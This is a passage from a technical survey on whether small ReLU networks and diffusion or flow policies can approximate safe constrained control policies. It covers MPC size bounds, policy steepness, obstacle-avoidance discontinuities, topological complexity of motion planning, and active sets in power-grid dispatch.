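Each unit acts as a switch, and each region corresponds to a combination of switch positions. The number of regions can therefore grow exponentially with the number of actions, while the number of units grows only in proportion to it. A network this small is enough because the limits on different actions do not interact, unlike the constraints of the lasso.

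### Small networks that come close

Most of Karg and Lucia's experiments test networks that approximate the exact policy, from which they expected more than from exact copies. The experiments use two systems, each with four state variables and one input. The first consists of two masses joined by springs, and its exact policy has 2,317 regions. The second is a pendulum balanced on a cart, and its exact policy has 1,638. The networks learned from 25,952 and 88,341 examples of the exact controller's actions, respectively. The table shows the average time each controller needed to bring the system to rest over 10,000 simulated runs.

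| System | Controller | Memory (kB) | Extra settling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masses | exact, 2,317 regions | 691.9 | – |
| Masses | 6 layers of 6 units | 1.93 | 1.5% |
| Masses | 1 layer of 43 units | 2.02 | 12.5% |
| Masses | cubic polynomial | 2.00 | 40.7% |
| Pendulum | exact, 1,638 regions | 444.7 | – |
| Pendulum | 6 layers of 10 units | 4.77 | 3.8% |
| Pendulum | 1 layer of 120 units | 5.63 | 6.0% |
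| Pendulum | cubic polynomial | 2.00 | 127.6% |

The deep networks used about 0.28% and 1.07% of the exact controllers' memory. The paper's text gives 0.23% for the masses, but its memory figures give 0.28%. The first network closely approximated a policy with 2,317 regions using 36 units.

Settling time is a lenient test of safety, however. Karg and Lucia also counted the starting states from which a controller never broke a limit. The networks had 97.7% as many such states as the exact controller for the masses, and 95.1% as many for the pendulum. Clipping the output kept the force within its limits, so the extra violations must have been of limits on position, angle or speed.

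How small the error has to be depends on the closed loop. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* gives two sufficient conditions, neither of which involves the number of regions. If the largest error is below a certain threshold, the system ends up near its target. If the error also has a small enough Lipschitz constant close to the target, the system converges to the target itself. A mixed-integer program, which is an optimisation with some yes-or-no variables, computes the largest error and the Lipschitz constant exactly for a given network.

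### A size bound without the number of regions

A policy with a small Lipschitz constant cannot change much over a short distance, so a table of its values on a fine grid approximates it well. If the policy has $n$ inputs, each with a range of about $D$, and Lipschitz constant $L$, a table with error $\delta$ needs on the order of $(DL/\delta)^n$ entries, regardless of how many kinks the policy has between grid points. A ReLU network can store such a table.

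Li and You (2026), in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, built on this idea to prove the first explicit size bound for approximate MPC networks with a guarantee on the closed loop. Let the system have $n$ state variables and $m$ inputs, and let $D$ be the largest distance from the target among the states that the guarantee covers. Let $R$ be the size of the largest allowed action, and $r$ the radius of the largest ball around zero that fits inside the set of allowed actions. Choose whole numbers $a$ and $b$ with

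$$a^2b^2\log_3(a+2)\ \ge\ \left(524\sqrt{nm}\cdot\frac{R}{r}\cdot\frac{DL}{\delta}\right)^{n}.$$

Then, if $\delta$ is below a threshold that depends on the system, there is a network with

$$\text{width } m\,3^{n+3}\max\!\left(n\lfloor a^{1/n}\rfloor,\ a+2\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\text{depth } 11b+19+2n$$

that stays within $\delta$ of the MPC policy and never exceeds the action limits. It also steers the system into a neighbourhood of the target whose size is proportional to $\delta$.

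The ratio $R/r$ comes from the action limits. If the exact policy chooses an action on a limit, even a small error can violate that limit. Li and You therefore have the network imitate a policy with slightly tighter limits, so that its actions stay within the real limits despite its errors. Moving every limit inwards by $\varepsilon$ can shift an action by up to $\varepsilon R/r$, so an elongated set of allowed actions leaves less room for error.

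The number of constraints does not appear in the bound. $R/r$ is 1.0005 for the 100-sided polygon that stood in for a circle and 1.41 for a square, so the square would get the larger bound if everything else were equal. The number of inputs to the network matters much more. With $a$ fixed, halving the error multiplies $b$ by $2^{n/2}$, which is 2 for a system with two states and 64 for one with twelve. Constraints can still affect the bound indirectly by changing $L$ or the set of states that the guarantee covers.

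Li and You checked the theorem on a double integrator with a ten-step horizon, whose policy has 115 regions and a Lipschitz constant of 1.41. At the largest error the theorem permits, about 0.0078, one valid network has 2,223 layers, each about 666,000 units wide, for a total of roughly $9.9\times10^{14}$ parameters.

They then trained a network with three hidden layers of eight units (177 parameters) to minimise a smooth version of the largest error rather than the average error. They used mixed-integer programs to prove that, for every state in the guaranteed set, the network's output is within $1.43\times10^{-5}$ of the policy with tighter limits. The distance to the original MPC policy is at most $9.05\times10^{-4}$, nearly all of which comes from the tightening. All 60 simulated runs from near the edge of the set stayed inside it and entered the guaranteed neighbourhood within nine steps.

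The theorem's network is more than five trillion times larger than the one that worked, so the bound is useless as a guide to practical size. It does establish that the required size cannot exceed a limit set by steepness, dimension and shape, however many regions the policy has.

The small network is weaker evidence than it seems that a network can work with fewer pieces than the policy it imitates. A single layer of 24 units can divide a plane into 301 regions, more than the policy's 115. The policy is also simpler than you would expect from its region count, because on 72% of the set the input is at one of its two limits, so only two constant formulas apply there.

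A larger example has 12 state variables, three inputs and a 20-step horizon, and its regions are impractical to compute. The right-hand side of the theorem's inequality is about $10^{67}$ even at the largest permitted error. Networks with 77,187 parameters nevertheless controlled the simulated system without any state leaving the safe set.

Their main weakness was inaccuracy near the target, which was unrelated to the number of regions. No limit is active there, so the exact policy is a single linear formula. A network trained for the same accuracy everywhere had an error of about 0.001 near the target, and the system came to rest slightly off the target. From a start only 0.001 away, its cost was 340 times that of exact MPC in one version and 560 times in another. Li and You reduced the problem by magnifying the inputs near the target and shrinking the outputs there. The cost then stayed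 within 4% of that of exact MPC, but the largest error far from the target rose from about 0.01 to as much as 0.18.

The guarantee covers a fixed target, with the state as the only input. Li and You leave moving targets to future work. The table argument also applies when the task is an input, but each number that describes the task adds one to the exponent $n$.

### When constraints make a policy steeper

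The rule that fixed limits never make a policy steeper, in the distance that the cost defines, has a short proof. Let $p$ and $q$ be the points of a convex set closest to $a$ and $b$. Seen from $p$, the rest of the set lies at an angle of at least 90 degrees to the direction of $a$, and the same is true of $q$ and $b$:

$$(a-p)\cdot(q-p)\le0,\qquad(b-q)\cdot(p-q)\le0.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives

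$$\lVert p-q\rVert^2\ \le\ (a-b)\cdot(p-q)\ \le\ \lVert a-b\rVert\,\lVert p-q\rVert,$$

so $p$ and $q$ are never further apart than $a$ and $b$. The number of faces plays no part in this. In ordinary distance some increase is possible. If the cost curves 100 times as strongly in one direction as in another, fixed limits can make the plan at most ten times as steep.

Limits that move with the task can do much more. Suppose an agent chooses a point $(u_1,u_2)$ above a floor and below a sloping ceiling that meets the floor at a small angle $\varphi$:

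$$u_2\ge0,\qquad u_1\sin\varphi+u_2\cos\varphi\le\tau.$$

The agent should get as close as possible to the point $(1,0)$, and the task sets the position $\tau$ of the ceiling. As long as the ceiling blocks the way, the best point is the corner where it meets the floor, at

$$u_1=\frac{\tau}{\sin\varphi},\qquad u_2=0.$$

If the ceiling moves by some distance, the corner shifts by $1/\sin\varphi$ times that distance. This factor is about 10 when $\varphi$ is 0.1 radian and about 100 when it is 0.01 radian. This policy has only two pieces, one where the agent is stuck in the corner and one where it reaches its goal. The box has 59,049 regions and a Lipschitz constant of 1.

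This steepness comes from the inverse of $G_AH^{-1}G_A^\top$ in the formula for a critical region. When $H$ is the identity and the two active constraints have rows of length 1, the determinant of $G_AH^{-1}G_A^\top$ is $\sin^2\varphi$. As the constraints become parallel, the determinant approaches zero and the entries of the inverse grow without limit.

Adding constraints can therefore make a policy steeper by leaving smaller angles between them. Neighbouring sides of the 100-sided polygon differ in direction by only 0.063 radian, so if the task moves one side, the corner at its end shifts 16 times as far. This would affect few tasks, because such a blunt corner is the closest allowed point only for targets in a thin wedge beyond it. The sharp corner under the ceiling is the closest point for almost every target further along the floor. Requiring robustness against disturbances can also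 make a policy steeper, even with no active constraints.

### Steepness and the error between sampled tasks

Suppose a learner knows the teacher's action at tasks spaced $h$ apart and joins these points with straight lines. Take a new task at distance $s$ from the known task on its left. The teacher's action differs from the one on the left by at most $Ls$ and from the one on the right by at most $L(h-s)$. The straight line weights the two known actions by $(h-s)/h$ and $s/h$, so the error is at most

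$$\frac{h-s}{h}\,Ls+\frac{s}{h}\,L(h-s)=\frac{2Ls(h-s)}{h}\ \le\ \frac{Lh}{2}.$$

The limit on the error between neighbouring points does not depend on how many kinks lie between them. With a spacing of 0.1, the limit is 0.05 for a policy of steepness 1 and 0.5 for one of steepness 10. The actual error can be smaller. Under the sloping ceiling, for example, the slope drops from 10 to 0 at a single kink, where the error can reach 0.25, ten times the maximum for the clipped map. A trained network need not join the points with straight lines, so the limit also depends on the network's own steepness.

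The effect of steepness multiplies with each additional task number. Suppose each of $n$ task numbers ranges from −2 to 2, and the learner copies the action of the nearest example on a grid. Distance is the largest difference in any one task number. Keeping the error to at most 0.1 then takes $20^n$ examples at steepness 1 and $200^n$ at steepness 10. For two task numbers, that is 400 examples compared with 40,000.

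These are also worst-case figures and, like the region count, can mislead. For the box on ten actions, the grid would need $20^{10}$ examples, about $10^{13}$. A learner that already knows each action depends only on its own target needs 20, since one example can cover all ten actions at once. How hard a policy is to learn depends on whether the learner can find this kind of structure, which neither steepness nor the number of regions measures.

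### How many pieces trained networks have

The evidence against the conjecture so far comes mostly from theoretical constructions and networks that succeeded in small tests. Trained networks generally have far fewer pieces than their size permits, which suggests that training might fail to find a policy even when a small network could represent it.

A deep network can have a very large number of pieces. Each layer can be designed to fold its input like a sheet of paper, and each fold doubles the number of pieces. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, cite a sawtooth function with $2^n$ teeth that a network can compute with only $3n+4$ units. They found that adding slight random noise to the weights removes most of its pieces. They proved that with random initial weights, the average number of pieces along a line is proportional to the number of units,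 whatever the depth. In their experiments on images of handwritten digits, the ratio of pieces to units was close to 1 at the start and changed little during training.

The reason is that a unit adds a kink only where its input crosses the unit's threshold. An input that swings back and forth across the threshold many times needs steep slopes or very precise coordination between weights. The sawtooth has both, and its slope is $2^{n+1}$ if its teeth are 1 high and together span an interval of length 1.

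With more inputs, the typical number of regions is about $N^n/n!$ for $N$ units and $n$ inputs, according to Hanin and Rolnick's *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019). A network with three layers of 32 units and two inputs should therefore have about 4,608 regions before training. Hanin and Rolnick trained this network to memorise random labels, a task where extra regions should help. The number of regions rose only by a small factor, and training failed altogether on the largest set of labels.

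This shortage would not affect most of the control policies in the literature. A single layer of 30 units in general position divides a plane into 466 regions, more than the 437 of the double integrator with a 15-step horizon. For the model helicopter, with six states and 2,528 regions, 13 units could produce 4,096. The number of regions alone therefore does not rule out such small networks, but they would work only if their regions were also in the right places. A shortage is more likely for a policy with thousands of pieces along one line, such as the worst-case lasso.

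Work on learned control policies suggests that good behaviour often needs few pieces. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks with 32 to 192 units to move simulated bodies, such as a running cheetah, by trial and error. All sizes came near the best known scores. For the cheetah, the number of region crossings along the final policy's path rose by only about 50% over training. The density of regions depended mainly on the number of units. However, these tasks reward fast movement and impose no separate safety limits, so the results cannot show whether a safe policy would need more pieces.

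Even the number of regions a trained network actually has may overstate its complexity. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that many regions are locally redundant, because neighbouring regions have similar formulas.

Qi and colleagues come closer to testing whether functions with more pieces are harder to learn. They trained networks with three hidden layers of equal width, up to 64 units each, on one-input functions with a known number of pieces. They counted a run as successful if its error never exceeded 0.02.

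| Pieces in the function | Units in the smallest successful network |
|---|---|
| 4 | 108 |
| 8 | 150 |
| 12 | 138 |
| 16 | 144 |
| 24 | none succeeded |
| 32 | none succeeded |

A single hidden layer can represent any of these functions with as many units as the function has pieces, one for each bend and one to set the first slope. Training needed at least nine times as many units, and it failed completely at 24 pieces, even with 192 units. This is some of the best evidence for the learning claim, but it is thin because each setting had only three runs and the required size did not rise steadily between 8 and 16 pieces. The experiment also sorts the functions only by their number of pieces. More pieces on the same interval can mean steeper slopes or sharper bends, so the number of pieces itself may not have caused the failures.

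Qi and colleagues also repeated the test with random labels on points in a plane. Their network began with about 1,150 regions. After 10,000 passes through the data, it had about 3,900 regions when trained on 500 points, but only 68 when trained on 10,000 points. With 10,000 points it also failed to separate the classes. Random labels change abruptly between close neighbours, so this task requires a function with many pieces and extreme steepness. Active constraints in a convex problem with a strictly convex cost do not produce such jumps.

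Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2025), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, found a way to train networks to use more pieces. They restricted the weights of a network four units wide so that each layer folds its input once, which guarantees $2^d$ pieces at depth $d$. On smooth convex functions of one variable, networks with five hidden layers reached errors several orders of magnitude below those of ordinary networks of the same size. The ordinary networks had enough units to do far better, so the way training set their weights limited their accuracy. The method is designed for convex functions of one variable, and its extension to several inputs is still preliminary. Nobody has shown that it helps a network learn a constrained policy.

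## Constraints that force safe actions to jump between similar tasks

Convex constraints and a strictly convex cost keep the best policy continuous, so the policies discussed so far could be steep but rarely jumped. But many safety constraints are not convex. An obstacle, a no-fly zone or a banned range of speeds removes options from the middle and leaves allowed options on either side. A slight change in the task can then make the best safe action jump from one side to the other.

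### A gap in the middle of the options

In the reversed clipping example, with its forbidden middle, the agent wants $u=t$ but must keep $|u|$ at least 1. The best action is

$$u^*(t)=\begin{cases}t&|t|\ge1\\-1&-1<t<0\\1&0<t<1,\end{cases}$$

and at $t=0$ the actions −1 and 1 are equally good. With limits at the edges, every action between two allowed actions is also allowed, so a policy can slide from one to the other. Here the way from −1 to 1 leads through forbidden actions, and a continuous policy that uses both sides must take every one of them for some task, including 0, the worst violation possible.

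The share of tasks this affects depends on how steeply the output can change from one task to the next. With a slope of at most 100, the output can only go from −1 to 1 over a band of tasks at least 0.02 wide. If tasks are spread evenly from −2 to 2, that band contains at least 0.5% of them. The minimum rises to 5% with a slope of at most 10, and to half with a slope of at most 1.

Common performance measures barely reflect the problem. A policy that equals the best one except for a straight ramp of slope 100 around $t=0$ has an average imitation error of 0.0025, and there is a 61% chance that 100 random test tasks all miss the ramp.

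A continuous policy can avoid the forbidden zone by staying on one side of it. The policy $u=\max(1,t)$ is safe for every task and has a slope of at most 1. But for $t=-2$ it outputs 1, three units from the agent's target. Over the tasks from −2 to 2, its average squared distance from the target is 2.25, compared with 0.17 for the best safe policy.

In the plane, the best policy can jump even when the allowed actions form a single connected area. Suppose the task is a target point and the agent chooses the closest point outside a disc of radius 1. As the target moves from just left of the centre to just right of it, the closest point jumps from the left side of the disc to the right. By a standard theorem of topology, any continuous policy that leaves targets on the rim where they are must send some target inside the disc to the exact centre. If the policy's slope is at most 100, every target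 within 0.01 of that one also gets a forbidden action. These targets make up only about 0.002% of a square that runs from −2 to 2 in both directions, so random tests are even less likely to find them.

An action can jump even when the behaviour it produces is continuous. Jongeneel, Scolamiero and Johansson (2026), in *On necessary conditions for feedback stabilizability*, consider a point on a line that must always move at speed 1, to the left or to the right, and should settle at 0. A continuous policy would have to choose the same direction everywhere, so a point starting on one side of 0 would keep moving away from it. The policy that always moves towards 0 works, and although its action jumps at 0, the point's position changes continuously.

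### Why a continuous policy cannot pass an obstacle on both sides

A vehicle approaching an obstacle must choose which side to pass on, and the choice affects the rest of its journey. *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) analyses this situation. It assumes that the vehicle's motion is a Lipschitz continuous function of its state and action, meaning that the function has no jumps and its steepness is bounded. It also assumes that the policy is a Lipschitz continuous function of the current state. The vehicle must avoid the forbidden region throughout and be in a goal region at time $T$. The goal region has no holes, so any loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving it.

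Their infeasibility theorem says that if the possible starts include a loop around the obstacle, no continuous policy can bring every start safely to the goal. Suppose a continuous policy could, and one vehicle set off from each point of the loop at the same time. Vehicles that start close together would stay close together, so they would always form an unbroken loop, and this loop would move gradually. At time $T$ it would lie in the goal region, where it could shrink to a point. The loop would then have gone from surrounding the obstacle to being a single point without ever crossing the obstacle, which is impossible in the plane.

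The suboptimality theorem holds even when the starts do not surround the obstacle. Suppose the best route from start $a$ passes the obstacle on the right, and the best route from a nearby start $b$ passes it on the left. These two routes, joined at one end through the goal region and at the other through the starts between $a$ and $b$, form a loop around the obstacle. If a continuous policy used both routes, its routes from the starts in between would fill the loop, so at least one of them would hit the obstacle. A safe continuous policy must therefore give up one of the two best routes.

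The theorems do not determine how many starts fail, but their assumptions imply a lower limit. If the distance between two vehicles can grow by at most a factor of $e^{K}$ per second, then two vehicles that end up on opposite sides of an obstacle of width $w$ after $T$ seconds must have started at least $we^{-KT}$ apart. The starts that fail lie in this gap. With $w=2$ metres, $T=6$ seconds and $K=1$, the gap can be as narrow as half a centimetre. Because small differences grow over the journey, even a policy that is not very steep can have a tiny band of failures.

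### Tests on simulated cars and a robot

Zou and colleagues compared continuous policies with one that can jump, which they trained using a method they call multimodal policy optimisation (MUPO). The network proposes two actions, each the centre of a bell curve, and gives each a probability. The vehicle takes the more probable action, so its action jumps when the other proposal becomes more probable. MUPO also limits how sharply the network's outputs can change with its input, so that the policy jumps by switching between proposals rather than through a very steep slope.

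The forbidden-middle example shows why this works. One proposal can be $\max(1,t)$ and the other $\min(-1,t)$. Each needs a single ReLU unit and has a slope of at most 1. If the agent uses the first for positive tasks and the second for negative ones, it reproduces the best policy everywhere except at the tie. A wrong choice near $t=0$ would reduce performance slightly, but the action would still be safe. A small network can therefore produce the jump if its output can switch between the two proposals.

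In the Bypass driving task, a simulated car had to steer around a stationary obstacle and return to its path. In the Encounter task, a vehicle approached from the left at constant speed, and the car had to speed up to pass first or brake to give way. Zou and colleagues trained MUPO, along with DSAC and SAC, two established methods with continuous policies. MUPO and DSAC earned similarly high rewards, more than SAC, and they appeared to satisfy the constraints from random starts.

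The difference appeared when Zou and colleagues chose the starts deliberately. In Bypass, they placed the car on the centre line and one centimetre to either side of it. MUPO switched sides abruptly, while DSAC changed its steering smoothly and violated the constraint in between. In Encounter, too, only MUPO switched abruptly between speeding up and braking. The starts that lead to violations form a band less than a centimetre wide. Zou and colleagues argue that earlier studies overlooked the problem because random starts almost never fall in this band.

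Zou and colleagues repeated the comparison with a warehouse robot that drove at 0.3 metres per second towards a square obstacle. With the continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started to the side but hit it when it started in the centre. With the MUPO policy, it avoided the obstacle from every start they show. They do not report how many runs they made, so the results do not show how often either policy fails.

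They also write that a continuous policy inevitably violates the constraints in Bypass. The theorem does not establish this, at least for the starting positions they describe, which lie side by side in front of the obstacle. Because these positions do not surround the obstacle, a continuous policy that always passed on the left could be safe for all of them if the road were wide enough. DSAC failed because it tried to use both sides.

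### Ways around the theorem

One way to avoid the jump is to change which starting positions the policy has to handle. A road planner could send every vehicle into the left lane well before the obstacle, so that none starts in the centre. The policy then never has to choose a side, because the planner has already chosen one.

The theorem rules out being safe and reaching the goal by time $T$ from every start, so another option is to let some vehicles arrive late or not at all. A vehicle that can stop may stay safe by getting stuck in front of the obstacle. *Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems* (2025) describes such deadlocks as a known problem of smooth controllers that avoid obstacles. A stuck vehicle would get a perfect safety score on a benchmark that counts only collisions.

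Memory helps if it can hold a discrete choice. A stored number that always starts at the same value and then changes continuously is another state variable, so the loop argument still applies. A controller that stores "left" or "right" can give different actions in the same place, depending on the earlier choice. *Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems* uses this remedy, with two modes that each have their own steering signal. The first choice still has a threshold where similar starts lead to different sides, but after that, small disturbances need not make the vehicle switch sides.

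A randomized policy's action probabilities can change smoothly between tasks, although its actions still jump. In the forbidden-middle example, suppose that when $t$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, the agent chooses 1 with probability $t+\tfrac12$ and −1 otherwise. Both actions are safe, and the probability of choosing 1 rises smoothly from 0 to 1 across this range. A vehicle that randomly chose a side at every step could swerve back and forth until it hit the obstacle, so it would have to choose once and remember the choice.

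However, copying a safe random teacher is dangerous. A student that minimises squared error learns the teacher's average action, which is $2t$ here. That action is in the forbidden zone for every task between −0.5 and 0.5, a quarter of the tasks from −2 to 2. The jump itself caused unsafe actions on only 0.5% of tasks at slope 100, so two conflicting answers to the same task can lead to unsafe actions on far more tasks than a clean switch between neighbouring tasks.

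### What diffusion and flow policies add

Much recent work on robot learning deals with such conflicting answers. Researchers call each cluster of good actions a *mode*, and a choice with several clusters *multimodal*. A *diffusion policy* starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an action, so one observation can lead to different actions. *Flow matching* trains a network to turn noise into actions along smooth paths. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard argument for both methods. When the data include routes to the left and right of an obstacle, a policy that predicts a single bell curve may average them and crash, whereas diffusion and flow policies can represent both routes.

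The best evidence for this comes from *Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC* (Marquez Julbe, Nubert and colleagues, 2025). They trained networks to copy an MPC controller for a robot arm with seven joints. The arm can reach most positions in several ways, and the solver began each run from a random guess, so the training data contained many plans for similar situations. In 8,750 simulated trials, the diffusion policy reached its target about 96% of the time, while a network trained on squared error did so 10% of the time. The MPC controller succeeded 93% of the time.

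The gain in safety was much smaller. Marquez Julbe and colleagues also placed a ball-shaped obstacle in the middle of the workspace and counted a simulated run as safe if it entered the obstacle by no more than 1% of its radius. The diffusion policy was safe in 88.5% of runs and the squared-error network in 80.3%. Drawing 100 plans from the diffusion policy and picking one that did not collide raised its rate to 95.1%, while the MPC teacher reached 100%. The squared-error network mostly failed at the task rather than at safety, so its low success rate is weak evidence of how often averaging leads to collisions.

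Plain diffusion was also unusable on the real arm because it switched between plans from one step to the next, which made the arm shake. Marquez Julbe and colleagues solved this by steering each new sample towards the previous command, a form of memory, and by using less noise in the last refinement steps. Together, these changes reduced their measure of switching from 3.00 to 0.01.

A policy that can represent several modes may not learn them. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested diffusion policies on a T-shaped block that a robot can push around clockwise or anticlockwise. They paired every demonstration with its mirror image, so both directions were equally common in the training data. Even so, across ten training runs, the policies used their more frequent direction in 97.6% of trials on average, and that direction differed between runs.

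Zhang and colleagues then used a formula to build a denoiser, the part that turns noise into actions, directly from the demonstrations. With the same sampling steps, it produced both directions about equally often. So diffusion can represent both modes, but ordinary training did not learn both. When they paired each action with nearby noise during training, the share of the less common mode rose by a factor of 6 to 14.6 in three simulated tasks.

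A policy that has collapsed to one direction, like the vehicle that always passes on the left, can still be safe. The collapse becomes a problem when something blocks that direction, because the policy has lost the alternative.

Other experiments cast doubt on how much multimodality matters in common benchmarks. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compared flow policies with ordinary regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. The two did about equally well on most tasks, and flow was clearly better only on a few that demand high precision. Replacing the flow policy's random action with the average of 64 samples hardly changed its success, which went from 0.97 to 0.95 on the block-pushing task. The average should have failed if the samples had split into two distant modes.

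Pan and colleagues attribute this to sparse data. With few demonstrations and high-dimensional observations, two conflicting actions rarely occur for nearly the same observation, so both kinds of policy learn to switch steeply between demonstrations. Marquez Julbe and colleagues had tens of millions of plans from a solver given random guesses, which makes conflicts much more likely. This difference probably explains most of the studies' apparent contradiction.

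Flow may offer little to a policy that has to jump between neighbouring tasks. Pan and colleagues proved that if the actions for each observation form a single cluster of a certain regular kind, the flow policy can be steeper than the network inside it by at most a constant factor, however many steps it takes. They also found that the flow policies were less steep than the regression policies on all three tasks they tested.

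*Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) points out that a continuous flow cannot split one connected cloud of noise into two separate modes. It either leaves thin bridges of unwanted outputs between the modes or becomes extremely steep. Suppose a flow policy turns a standard normal random number into −1 or 1 with equal probability. If its slope with respect to that number is at most 100, about 0.8% of its actions fall into the forbidden zone. This happens for every task where the policy keeps both options open, not just for tasks near the jump. A mixture policy like MUPO avoids the bridge because it selects a single proposal.

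*Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2026) uses a network only to propose the discrete choice of whether to pass each obstacle on the left or right. An MPC solver then computes the action under the safety constraints. The controller keeps its previous choice of sides unless the new one has a clearly lower objective value. In 100 simulated runs, it reached 93% of the success rate of an expert that tried every combination of sides. It took 18.6 milliseconds per step on one processor thread, compared with 35.5 milliseconds on sixteen threads for the expert.

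The side proposed for passing each obstacle has to depend on all the obstacles, because a neighbouring obstacle can block the gap. Lee and colleagues found that networks that processed each obstacle separately never changed sides when the gap closed and got stuck at blocked gates.

### How many continuous rules a planner needs

Passing each of $N$ obstacles on the left or right gives $2^N$ combinations. The expert of Lee and colleagues checks all 16 combinations for four obstacles, and *MM-LMPC* (2026) lists eight route patterns for three. The number of combinations grows exponentially, like the worst-case number of critical regions, but a planner does not need a separate rule for each one.

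A motion planner takes a start and a goal and returns a path between them. Farber (2001), in *Topological complexity of motion planning*, defined the *topological complexity* of a space as the smallest number of rules needed to cover all start–goal pairs. Each rule covers an open set of pairs, and its path must change continuously as the start or the goal moves. Farber proved that one rule is enough only if the whole space can shrink continuously to a point within itself.

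In a plane without obstacles, a straight line joins every start to every goal, so the topological complexity is 1. One obstacle raises it to 2, because the plane around the obstacle can shrink to a circle, and Farber shows that a circle needs two rules. One rule takes the shorter way round, which works unless start and goal are exactly opposite. The other always goes anticlockwise and covers the opposite pairs.

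With two or more obstacles, the number is 3. The plane outside the obstacles shrinks to a network of lines with one loop per obstacle. *Collision Free Motion Planning on Graphs* (Farber, 2004) gives the number as 1 for networks with no loops, 2 for networks with one loop, and 3 for networks with two or more.

A drawing shows why three rules are always enough. Draw a cut from each obstacle out to infinity so that no two cuts meet. The rest of the plane then has no loop around any obstacle, and one continuous rule can connect any two points in it. If exactly one of the start and the goal lies on a cut, another rule first moves that point slightly to a chosen side of its cut. If both lie on cuts, a third rule moves both. A new obstacle adds a cut, and the same three rules still cover every pair. (These three sets of pairs are not all open, but Farber shows that for spaces like this the count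 comes out the same.)

The number of rules therefore differs from the number of places where the path jumps. With ten obstacles, the planner still has three rules, but its route can change abruptly at any of ten cuts. A learner may need examples near every cut, and topological complexity does not measure how many cuts there are.

If the goal is fixed, two rules are enough for any number of obstacles, one for starts on a cut and one for all other starts. The third rule is needed only because the goal, and therefore the task, can vary.

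The number of rules rises further if the task also includes the positions of the obstacles. Cohen, Farber and Weinberger (2020), in *Parametrized topological complexity of collision-free motion planning in the plane*, compare this to a spymaster whose spies must avoid checkpoints that move every day. They proved that the complexity for $n$ robots and $m$ point obstacles is $2n+m-2$. They count from 0 where Farber counts from 1, so one robot needs $m+1$ rules. Roughly speaking, the cuts can't be drawn in advance when the obstacles move, because a cut that works for one layout may run into an obstacle in another.

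| Obstacles | Rules, one fixed goal | Rules, any goal | Rules, any goal and obstacle positions | Left–right combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 1,024 |

Even in the hardest of these cases, the number of rules grows only in proportion to the number of obstacles. Farber's 2004 paper also shows that if a planner may choose among several paths at random, with probabilities that vary continuously, the smallest number of paths it needs equals the topological complexity. For a robot among ten fixed obstacles, a mixture with three proposals could therefore be enough in principle. Each proposal would have to be an entire path, possibly a very complicated one, and nobody has shown that training would find these three.

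In three dimensions, a loop of starts can slip over the top of an obstacle and shrink, so Zou and colleagues' loop argument does not apply to a quadcopter that has to avoid banned cubes. But a sphere of starts around a cube cannot shrink to a point, and by Farber's theorem one continuous rule is still not enough. Farber and Weinberger (2022), in *Parametrized motion planning and topological complexity*, give values that amount to three rules for one robot among any number of fixed point obstacles in space, and $m+2$ if the positions of the $m$ obstacles vary. They say this flexibility requires the additional rules.

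## Which combinations of active constraints occur in power-grid dispatch

Worst-case counts include regions that an agent's tasks may never fall into. Power grids are a good place to count the regions that do occur, because grid operators solve the same constrained problem repeatedly as demand changes. Researchers have solved it for thousands of random demands on standard test grids and recorded the active set each time. Some researchers found a handful of active sets, while others found a new one in almost every sample.

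### Dispatch as a task-to-action map

*Optimal power flow* (OPF) is the problem of meeting electricity demand at the lowest cost without overloading any power station or line. In many US markets, operators recompute prices from it every five minutes, as Radovanovic, Nesti and Chen (2018), in *A Holistic Approach to Forecasting Wholesale Energy Market Prices*, explain. A widely used linear approximation, called DC-OPF, is

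$$\min_g\ \sum_i C_i(g_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i g_i=\sum_i d_i,\quad g^{\min}\le g\le g^{\max},\quad f^{\min}\le T(g-d)\le f^{\max}.$$

Here $g_i$ is the power generated at node, or *bus*, $i$ of the grid, $d_i$ is the demand there, and $C_i$ is the cost of generation. The matrix $T$ converts the surplus or shortage at each bus into flows along the lines. The limits on stations and lines are the safety constraints.

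In power-grid dispatch, the task is the demand to be met. Demand appears only on the right-hand side of the constraints, so generation is a piecewise affine function of demand. *Strategic Spatial Load Shifting and Market Efficiency* (2026) uses this structure to determine when moving consumption from one place to another lowers the system's cost.

Many studies use linear generation costs. Under a linear cost, a policy can jump if the task changes the cost, but here the task only moves the limits. Ng, Misra and colleagues (2018) note in *Statistical Learning for DC Optimal Power Flow* that such a problem always has an optimal policy that is continuous and piecewise affine. Their upper bound on the number of active sets is about $3\times10^{106}$ for a test grid with 300 buses, 69 generators and 411 lines.

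### Sampling until new active sets become rare

*Learning for Constrained Optimization* (Misra, Roald and Ng, 2019) introduces the DiscoverMass algorithm, which finds the active sets that matter in practice. The algorithm draws random demands, solves the dispatch problem for each, and lists the active sets found in the first $M$ samples. It then examines $W$ further samples and computes $R$, the share whose active set is not on the list. If $R$ is low enough, it stops. Otherwise, it increases $M$ by one and repeats the check.

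The share $R$ estimates the total probability of the active sets that are still missing. The chance that it is too low by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-W\varepsilon^2/2}$. Misra and colleagues wanted 99% confidence that the missing sets had a total probability of at most 5%. They chose $\varepsilon=0.04$, so the search could stop once $R$ fell to 1%, and $W$ had to be at least 13,259. The chance of an error that large at any one check is then at most about 1 in 40,000, so the search can check $R$ many times and still keep the total chance of error below 1%.

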